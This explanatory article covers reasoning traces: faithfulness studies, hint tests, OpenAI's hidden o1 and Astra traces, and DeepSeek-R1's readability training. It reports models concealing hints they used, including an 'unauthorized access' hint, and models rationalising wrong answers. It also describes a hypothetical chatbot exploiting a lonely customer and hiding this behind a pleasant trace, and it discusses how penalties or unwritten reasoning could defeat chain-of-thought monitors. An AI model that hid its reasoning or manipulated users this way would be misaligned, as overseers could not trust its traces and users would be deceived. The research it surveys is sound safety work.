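# Readable reasoning traces as a product feature and the incentives this creates

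## Reasoning traces and the people who want to read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Many AI products show some version of the trace above or beside the reply. Users look at it to decide whether to believe the answer, programmers debug with it, and safety researchers search it for signs of misbehaviour. A rival company that collects enough traces can train its own model on them. Nearly all of these readers want the trace to be readable, but a readable trace may not show how the model reached its answer, and a customer would find that much harder to check than readability.

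### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network takes in the whole text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and appends it, then repeats the process with the longer text. The model produces both the reasoning trace and the answer that follows it this way. Each token of the trace becomes input for every later step, so the model can use the trace as scratch paper, writing down a partial sum and using it a hundred tokens later. But the trace is not a log of the model's work, because it does not record the billions of operations behind each token.

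Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. For a maths problem, it can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one and ignores the working. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), longer traces let a model gain accuracy from extra computation at answer time instead of extra size, though past some length errors accumulate and accuracy falls.

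Readers often get a summary or an after-the-fact explanation instead of the raw trace, which is the trace exactly as the model produced it. A trace summary is a shorter retelling of the raw trace, usually written by a second model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that a different model writes its summaries and that it bills them for the full trace, not the summary. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that the model generates once the answer exists, and it isn't presented as the reasoning that produced the answer. Examples include the reasons given in the reply itself and the model's response when a user asks "how did you get that?"

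### Legible, faithful, persuasive

Suppose a user photographs an invoice that lists three items at $48, $27 and $35, with a total of $110 printed at the bottom, and asks a model to add up the items. The model takes its answer from the printed total but writes: 8 + 7 + 5 is 20, write 0 and carry 2; 4 + 2 + 3 plus the carried 2 is 11; total 110. Anyone can follow this calculation, and anyone who checks it will accept the answer, even though the model didn't get the answer that way.

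Text is legible if a person can read and follow it easily, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer, and persuasive if it makes a reader more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. The invoice working is legible and persuasive but unfaithful, which does no harm unless the printed total is wrong. If the shop had mistakenly printed $120, the model would write "carry 3" and arrive at 120, and a hurried reader would accept it. A trace that read "the bottom line gives 120, so 120" would be faithful, less persuasive and more useful to the customer. Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, and over-reliance means doing so when the answer is wrong, which neatly laid-out working encourages.

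A model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tools that identify parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The model gave that explanation after answering, but the working it wrote before an answer could also be misleading. When it had to find the cosine of a large number and had a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there. The tools capture only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so researchers cannot yet use them to check a trace thousands of words long.

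Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness in measurable terms. In faithful reasoning, the prompt (P) influences the answer (A) through the trace (C), so influence runs P → C → A, while in unfaithful reasoning some of it bypasses the trace and runs P → A. A faithful trace should be sufficient, so that knowing C leaves little uncertainty about A (the entropy H(A|C) is low). It should be complete, so that once C is known the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer (the conditional mutual information I(P;A|C) is near zero). It should also be necessary, so that changing C changes A. The invoice working is sufficient, since a reader could get 110 from it, but it is not necessary. If someone alters a digit in the working, the model still answers 110, because it took that number from the bottom of the page. A reader cannot discover this from the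 working alone and has to test whether changing it changes the answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much single steps in a trace contribute to the answer. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish it many times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The change in that rate from one cut to the next measures the step's contribution. In one geometry problem, two self-checks looked interchangeable, each starting with "Alternatively, maybe" and raising a possible mistake. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error in the placement of one point and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When asked to pick out the steps that mattered, capable language models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the attainable score. Liu, Zhang and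 Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, so a right answer is not good evidence that the trace is faithful.

### The hint test

The usual way to test faithfulness from outside is to plant a known influence and check whether it appears in the trace. In April 2025 Anthropic published such a test of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers asked each question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was fake metadata containing the answer. In a more worrying one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized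 access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

If the model switched to the hinted option when asked again, the researchers inferred that the hint had caused the switch, with a correction for switches that would happen by chance. Another model then read the trace and judged whether it disclosed the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and R1's did 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19% for R1.

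Traces that left out a hint the model had used were on average substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions, and a reader who takes length for thoroughness would trust the wrong traces. Anthropic also trained models with a reward for picking wrong options that hints pointed to. The models learned to take the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time, and often argued instead that the wrong option was right. Training Claude on hard maths and coding problems raised the disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

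A model that switches its answer to match a hint may not have used the hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduced the Claude 3.7 result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) but pointed out that a model can fail a question once and solve it, or guess correctly, the next time. This inflates the count of undisclosed hints when the hint is correct, but does little to explain switches to a wrong answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) disputes the method's other assumption, that a trace is unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. A hint can affect the answer through the reasoning in the trace without being named there, and larger token budgets raised mentions to as much as 90% in some settings. Both objections are fair, but a trace that doesn't name an influence is of little use to someone reading it to find out about that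 influence.

### Measurements on newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using only hints toward wrong answers. Of 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option, 69.7% had traces that disclosed the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure was lowest when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest when it was a stolen answer key (79.4%). Models with longer traces did not disclose hints consistently more or less often. This result compares different models, so it does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long and short traces from the same model.

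R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was looser. The judging alone can change the score considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The lenient classifiers mostly looked for a mention of the hint, while the strictest required the trace to present it as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under one classifier and seventh under another. The rise from 39% to 74.8% is therefore not evidence that traces have become more faithful.

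The broadest run, by the safety organisation Redwood Research in 2026, covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series. People designed the experiments and an AI research system carried them out. Anthropic had written in several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, that recent Claude models barely use such hints any more, but Redwood found that they still do. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the higher rates in the group and rarely mentioned them. The result for R1 again differed from Anthropic's. With a recent Claude model as judge, R1's traces looked far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, but with Claude 3 Opus as judge, the figure fell close to Anthropic's. For the newest closed models, Redwood had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hints.

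Planted hints are artificial, but the same gap appears without them. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its trace. The model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when it was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last.

The raw trace still reveals much more than the reply does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the trace and the reply separately for words connected with it. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Keyword search is crude, but with a gap this large, someone who reads only the reply is poorly placed to tell whether the model used a hint.

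Traces are also more informative when the model needs them to reach its answer. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot and Yixiong Hao (2026) tested 11 models with hints that required some computation, for example that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. The models seldom followed these hints, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation in the trace. They often followed simple hints without mentioning them, GPT-5.5 most of all. METR had found the same pattern a year earlier. This pattern matters for monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its trace. A trace may omit a good deal and still expose a sabotage plan if the plan is too complicated to carry out without writing it down. A shopper who wants to know why the model recommended one product over another has no such protection, because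 the model can favour a product for its position in a list without writing out any reasoning.

### What each reader wants

Users want a short, easy-to-follow trace so they can quickly decide whether to believe the answer. They can tell whether a trace is readable, but not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Developers building on the model want more detail so they can see where a prompt went wrong, which is partly why Anthropic makes the first lines of its summaries more detailed. They also need the trace to be faithful, because a clear explanation that identifies the wrong cause would waste their time.

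A company selling a reasoning model wants to earn customers' trust, keep delays short, and control what the model reveals. Anthropic lists "preventing misuse" among the aims of its summaries, and on Claude 5 and later models it hides the thinking text unless a developer asks for a summary. Safety monitors want the raw trace because it can contain things the reply leaves out, including signs of deception. Rival companies also want the raw trace for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding its models' raw traces.

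Monitors and rivals want the same reasoning traces, so a seller that hides them from rivals also hides them from every monitor who does not work for the seller. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this result at OpenAI, where customers get summaries and a token count, which limits what they can monitor for themselves.

### How those wants reach training

A preference changes a model only once it becomes a score or a training example. It can do so by several routes.

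- Raters score what they read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from people's judgements, or from a model that imitates them. If the raters see the trace or the explanation, whatever pleases them in it earns reward.
- The grader sees the trace. An automated grader may take in the trace along with the answer, and graders known as process reward models score it step by step. Du and colleagues give a reason for caution here, since the text only partly shows which steps did the work. Penalising unwelcome thoughts carries its own risk, that the thoughts leave the trace and the behaviour stays.
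- The developer rewards readability directly, for instance with a bonus for keeping to one language.
- The model imitates polished text. People's written explanations are in its training data, and developers can add tidy worked solutions. Anthropic suggests this as the source of the carried 1: the model learned to explain sums from people, and had to learn to do them by itself.

The same training methods can reward faithfulness. Jia and colleagues list methods that score a trace by whether it helps a second model predict what the model that wrote it will do when the prompt changes, or by how accurately a monitor can judge the model from it. These methods typically require running an extra model during training.

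## OpenAI o1: a reasoning trace kept from its buyers

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. But customers could not read the model's reasoning traces. ChatGPT showed its users only a summary of the trace. Developers who used the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model, got neither the trace nor a summary, although they paid for every token of the trace.

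### The case OpenAI made

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), discusses the decision in two short paragraphs, mostly about monitoring. The company reasoned that if a trace is faithful and legible, its staff can use it to "read the mind" of the model, and might one day search it for signs that the model is manipulating a user. Such a search would reveal little if training had taught the model what to leave out, so OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace. This reasoning depends on the trace being faithful, but the post included no test of whether o1's traces were, and the later hint experiments on other models found many traces that left out an influence on the answer.

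OpenAI said it did not want users to see an "unaligned" trace. A trace that hasn't been trained to be polite or safe will sometimes be rude or unsafe. For example, a model asked how to make a poison might work through the ingredients before deciding to refuse, and anyone who could read the trace would have the recipe. This is a decent reason to hide raw traces from the general public, but a much weaker reason to hide them from a safety researcher under contract.

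OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage, without explaining either. A summary is quicker to read than thousands of tokens of false starts, but the company had already seen that people enjoy watching a model reason. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, recalled in a post reproduced by Mezha (2025) that when OpenAI briefed people before the launch, seeing the trace live was usually their "aha" moment.

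In the safety section of the same announcement, OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". This seems to conflict with the rule against training the trace. The two are compatible if OpenAI taught o1 to consult its safety rules while reasoning but never scored the trace for obeying them. OpenAI did not explain where it drew that line, and customers could not check.

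### From a complaint to a blander trace

OpenAI stated its rule against training the trace but didn't explain why showing the trace would put that rule at risk. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a pro-disclosure essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains that a company that shows the trace has an incentive to moderate it during training.

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot to cancel her subscription, and the trace beside the reply reads "she mentioned living alone, so say the other members will miss her". She posts a screenshot, and complaints pour in. The company's engineers add a penalty for traces of this kind and train the model again. But the grader only sees text. It gives the same score to a model that has stopped exploiting lonely customers and to a model that still does it but now writes "I'll mention the community benefits". New wording is the smaller change,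 so training may well settle on it. Customers then get the same manipulative reply with a pleasant trace beside it, and a monitor searching for manipulation finds nothing. (OpenAI later tested what such penalties do to a trace, in an experiment that belongs with the other cases of grading the trace.)

The argument for hiding traces is weak where it assumes that complaints will lead to training. A company could publish its traces, put up with the screenshots and refuse to train on the traces. But it would have to hold to that refusal every time a trace embarrassed it, whereas hiding the traces removes the temptation with a single decision, so the argument depends on how far a company can trust itself to keep refusing.

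Hiding a trace from buyers also blocks only one of the ways preferences can influence it. An automated grader can still read the trace, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some raw traces, even though the public could not see them. However, OpenAI did use its reserved option to monitor the traces, so monitoring was more than a pretext for hiding them. By September 2026 it was running monitors that read the raw traces across all tool-using traffic on its GPT-6 Astra model, including customers' traffic.

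### What a rival could do with the trace

To distil a reasoning model, a rival sends it many problems and trains its own model to predict the responses. If the response contains only the answer, a hard maths problem yields just a few tokens of training material, such as "x = 7". The raw trace adds thousands of tokens containing the attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer, and the rival's model can learn from all of them.

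OpenAI's announcement did not mention distillation. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written on launch day, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. A few months later, according to a blog post by the headset brand VIVE, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, told Reddit users that revealing a model's whole thought process could make it easier for competitors to copy.

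It is unclear how well hiding the traces prevents distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1, as Asimov's Addendum notes. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek did so without access to o1's raw traces, presumably by training on other output.

### The developers' objection

Willison, who builds software on language models, was "not at all happy" with the decision. To him, running a complex prompt without seeing how the model evaluated it was "a big step backwards". Developers also had to pay for the hidden reasoning tokens, and OpenAI advised allowing about 25,000 of them for prompts that suited o1. Someone debugging a wrong answer might pay for that much reasoning, receive one paragraph, and have to guess how to change the prompt.

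Asimov's Addendum extends the objection beyond people who write prompts for a living to others, such as the clients of lawyers and the patients of doctors who consult a model. It proposes several levels of access, with full traces for businesses that use models in critical work, safety researchers and regulators. This would address OpenAI's worry about the general public seeing unaligned text, but would only partly address its worry about copying, because business customers can distil a model too.

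### February 2025: more to read, still a summary

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained partly to produce readable traces, and showed every user the full trace. This was very popular. On 31 January (dated by the blogger Reece, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. When one user asked whether OpenAI would show all the reasoning tokens, Altman promised "a much more helpful and detailed version of this, soon" and credited R1 (quoted in VIVE).

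OpenAI released the new version on 6 February, for the o3-mini model. Until then, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), users had seen only a high-level overview, and developers could hardly tell from it how to adjust a prompt. The new version gave a longer account of the steps, but still not the raw trace. OpenAI told TechCrunch, in a statement that iClarified reprinted, that it had "found a balance" in which o3-mini could "think freely" before the result was organised into a summary. Brown likewise called the new text a big step closer to the raw traces but not the traces themselves.

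R1 changed what customers could get elsewhere, and within weeks OpenAI was showing more of its models' reasoning. R1 had not affected the 2024 argument about monitoring or made an unaligned trace any safer to show, so competition determined how much customers could read. The raw trace stayed hidden for reasons that competition did not affect. The episode does not show whether OpenAI kept it hidden to preserve monitoring or to prevent distillation, since both are reasons to hide it.

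A separate mechanism produces the summary, so OpenAI can make it longer, friendlier or safer without retraining the model that reasons. This helps protect the raw trace from the pressure of users' preferences, but those preferences now act on the summary instead. OpenAI's stated aim for the o3-mini change was "more clarity and confidence in its responses". More confidence helps users only when the response is right, and leads to over-reliance when it is wrong.

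Developers have also complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that some requests came back with no summary. The reply described an "improved reasoning summary pipeline" for GPT-5 models, with plans to extend it to o3. Customers can notice when a summary is missing, but they can't tell whether one is accurate without the raw trace. I think this shows only that customers' complaints can't push OpenAI toward more accurate summaries, not that OpenAI trades accuracy for approval.

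### What buyers get in late 2026

The arrangement has barely changed in two years. OpenAI's current developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, states that the API does not return raw reasoning and that developers pay for it as output. Developers can now request a summary, but for the latest models OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation. ChatGPT also hides most of the trace, according to Raschka, a machine-learning researcher.

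The guide includes a sample summary of about 75 words for the question "What is the capital of France?" It describes the answer as a well-known fact, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and states a plan to be clear and direct "without any extra fluff". The reply is a six-word sentence. The summary gives a pleasant impression of care but no information with which to check the answer, though this answer needs little checking.

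The 2024 announcement did not name distillation, but efforts to prevent it now shape small details of the product. When developers store a conversation themselves, OpenAI gives them the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so they can send it back with the next message but cannot read it. The API discards this reasoning if they switch to a less capable model or to another organisation's account, which OpenAI calls "one of our safeguards against distillation". With GPT-6.2, it also discards the reasoning if someone has edited the earlier conversation. Presumably OpenAI fears that a weaker model or an edited conversation could be used to extract the hidden text.

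OpenAI makes exceptions to this secrecy. In another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a programmer puzzled by a field for raw reasoning found that it gives full access for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can run gpt-oss and read every token, so OpenAI could not keep its reasoning secret. The company evidently accepts that the public may see some raw traces, at least from a model it already gives away.

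Some outside evaluators can also see the traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, tested Astra for three days and could see its trace on two of them. Apollo had no such access for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. Giving evaluators access under contract reveals little to rivals and shows no traces to the public, so concerns about distillation and users' complaints explain little when OpenAI withholds it.

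### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that nobody writes down

All of this assumes that the model writes its reasoning down. On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's improved performance would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer.

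An ordinary language model sends its input through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A looped model sends it through some or all of those layers more than once before picking the token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer network while storing the weights of only 22. Each round passes the next a list of numbers that no person can read as text.

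In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, Kahn (2026) says the loop replaces written reasoning, so only the final answer appears in words. Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a trace, but does more computation before each token. I think Raschka's description is more accurate, but the number of rounds matters a lot. A model adding up the invoice from earlier might skip writing "carry 2" if it has two rounds, while one with hundreds might finish a much harder problem without writing anything.

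OpenAI disputed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. That would rule out hundreds of rounds, but it would fit either a stack of layers that runs twice or an ordinary stack with twice as many layers. Kahn adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. However, Raschka, writing about a week after the release, found no official confirmation that Astra loops.

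Most of the critics worried about what comes next. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. But he warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence, according to remarks collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

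Whatever its architecture, Astra writes less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card reports shorter traces, more of them empty or nearly so, and a substantial fall in monitorability. When OpenAI prevented the models from writing any reasoning, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

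Raschka's innocent explanation is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to write down. This probably explains some of the shortening but not everything in the system card, because in two of the test environments Astra's traces remained less revealing than Sol's even when OpenAI compared traces of equal length. In one of them, a set of health questions, the testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. Oddly, Astra's final replies to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's had.

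OpenAI's denial about architecture is also narrow. In the card, the company says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its own trace on instruction. (Among traces of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.) The denial does not cover a model's ability to solve problems without a trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki et al. (2026) found that some architectural changes do improve that ability, as does better pretraining. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

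The commercial incentives have changed since 2024. At that time, a company that feared distillation and a company that wanted to monitor its model would both have let the model write freely and kept the text private. These aims conflict when a model can reason without writing. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and notes that unwritten reasoning is harder for a rival to copy. The savings may be smaller at scale. Raschka describes one comparison, at matched compute per token, in which they were about 7% to 18% of training compute. Saving compute and protecting against copying are now both reasons to shorten the trace, but monitoring requires a longer one. The buyer's summary suffers as well. If the trace is empty, there is nothing to summarise, and any account of the reasoning that the product still displays would have to be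 an after-the-fact explanation.

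## DeepSeek-R1: a training reward for readable reasoning

DeepSeek showed users R1's raw trace instead of a summary, so it had to make the trace itself readable through training. The company described this training in January 2025, and in more detail that September in *Nature*. The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), covers both R1 and an earlier experiment, R1-Zero, whose traces DeepSeek had not tried to make readable.

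### R1-Zero: rewards for the answer alone

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it discovered. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

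This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's traces grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternatives, often after writing "wait". But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training data. A correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in, so the model had no incentive to stay in one language.

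Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a general version of this point. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human text and a model's output, which grows when the model gives low probability to things people would write. When only correct answers are rewarded, drift has no upper limit, because the expected reward depends on how likely the right answer is and not on which trace leads to it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, does limit drift, because a model that drifts too far imitates the examples badly. The proof shows that answer-only rewards allow drift, but not that drift must make every trace unreadable.

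### Readable examples before reinforcement learning

For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable traces, a step it calls a cold start. The supplement to the Nature paper describes how the company made them:

1. R1-Zero solved each of several thousand problems many times, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that had correct answers and a readable format.
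2. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style.
3. A language model used those rewrites as examples and produced more in the same style. For traces that mixed languages, DeepSeek told its V3 model to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.
4. People checked the results again.

The supplement calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". DeepSeek had found that users considered responses more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning read like a person's first-person thoughts. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledged that this style reflects its own engineering rather than human-like intelligence, and it released R1 with the style despite knowing that it "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

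### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning again, this time with an additional reward for keeping the trace in one language:

Reward for language = (number of words in the target language) ÷ (total number of words)

Suppose the user asks about the invoice in English, and the trace reads "We add the three prices, 然后 check the printed 总数." The two Chinese words mean "then" and "total". If each counts as one word, eight of the ten words are English, and the reward is 0.8. With both words in English, it would be 1.0. Because the formula measures only which language the words belong to, the all-English trace would earn 1.0 even if the model had copied the total from the bottom of the page instead of adding the prices.

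DeepSeek adds this number directly to the other rewards. A loss of 0.2 looks small beside the 1 point for a correct answer, but the training method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Adjusted score = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

If all 16 attempts are correct and 15 are entirely in English, the remaining one, which scored 0.8 for language, gets an adjusted score of about −3.9. A single wrong answer among 16 attempts entirely in English would get the same score, because the division removes the difference in scale. On problems the model already solves reliably, the language reward can therefore affect training as strongly as the accuracy reward does on other problems. When a group contains several right and several wrong answers, accuracy usually has much more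 effect than language.

### What readability cost

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had learned from the same cold-start data as R1, but without the reward it still mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its maths results were about the same, and its coding results were slightly worse. Guo and colleagues accepted the loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the trace more readable. R1 is nearly a hundred times larger, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the reward reduced R1's performance.

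The readable examples may have cost more, at least at first. Guo and colleagues give these scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage of training:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
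| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference for the reply) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. The final R1 made up the loss on AIME but stayed behind R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese maths competition, and on GPQA Diamond. It scored far higher on how often a judge preferred its replies. The two models differ in too many ways to blame the remaining gaps on readability alone.

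Sullivan and Koller cite the performance lost to R1's language reward as support for another of their theorems, that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. The highest-scoring model would put all its probability on one answer, which alone makes the measured drift infinite, even if every trace is in plain English. They reply that if a model gives correct answers after traces that people would follow with wrong answers, the meaning of those traces has changed. But the theorem does not quantify how much accuracy a model loses in practice by keeping its traces readable, and the loss in DeepSeek's small experiment was slight.

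### Which rewards read the trace

DeepSeek selected for readability again before the last round of reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the partly trained model and removed those whose traces contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. For some of these, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace with short paragraphs and a conversational tone.

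In the last round of training, DeepSeek used two models as graders for general requests. The helpfulness grader scored only the final reply, which the researchers said would minimise interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader scored the trace as well, because harmful content could appear there too. The language reward still applied to the trace. For maths, code and logic, a program continued to check the answer and the format.

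DeepSeek therefore didn't let users' opinions of a reply's helpfulness directly shape the trace, but it did train the trace to look harmless. OpenAI had hidden o1's traces partly to avoid this kind of training. DeepSeek was showing the trace to users, so it had good reason to remove dangerous instructions from it. Guo and colleagues don't describe any test of whether R1 merely learned to leave unsafe thoughts out of the trace.

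Other developers of open-weight models have put similar or stronger pressure on traces, according to the forum post *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT*. MiniMax trained its M1 model's traces against a reward model that favoured length, and had to keep correcting the reward model as M1 exploited this preference. Alibaba's Qwen team removed traces that showed guesswork from the training examples for Qwen3. This filter could teach a model to hide guesses as well as to avoid them, because it drops correct guesses that the trace admits to but may keep guesses with an invented derivation.

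### Are readable traces better to learn from?

DeepSeek's training assumes that a company can improve traces for readers without making them much less useful to the model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces people prefer with the ones that work best as training examples. They used questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time, with the relevant facts supplied, and prepared four kinds of text to go with the correct answers:

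- R1's raw traces
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words
- after-the-fact explanations of the answers, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short traces from a program that picked out the relevant facts, which were correct by construction.

They fine-tuned four small models, two Llama and two Qwen, on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces were among the worst to train on.

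The reading test split 100 people into four groups of 25, and each group saw one kind of text. R1's traces came from the finished model, after all of DeepSeek's work on readability. Each person rated five examples from 1 to 5. On whether readers could follow each step without confusion, R1's traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. R1's traces were also the most mentally demanding to read, scoring 4.65 against 2.31 for the program's traces.

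The experiment does not show that unreadable text makes better training material, because R1's traces were also longer, which may have raised accuracy by itself. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions were easy enough for anyone to answer. But within these limits, the best text for training was clearly different from the best text for readers.

The ratings for faithfulness are more troubling. Bhambri and colleagues measured it by asking whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the supplied facts. On the question about gaps, the summaries scored 4.54 and R1's traces 3.33, even though a different model wrote the summaries after R1 had answered. A company that used such ratings to improve its traces would be rewarding completeness rather than faithfulness.

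A model can even learn from traces that make no sense for the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained small models on artificial school maths problems, for which a program could check every step. When they swapped the traces between unrelated problems, the models still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, without ever writing a valid trace. Models trained only on valid traces also wrote invalid ones, which accompanied 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems, although nothing in training had rewarded them for hiding anything. The researchers did not measure whether the traces were faithful, but a correct answer was poor evidence that its trace was valid.

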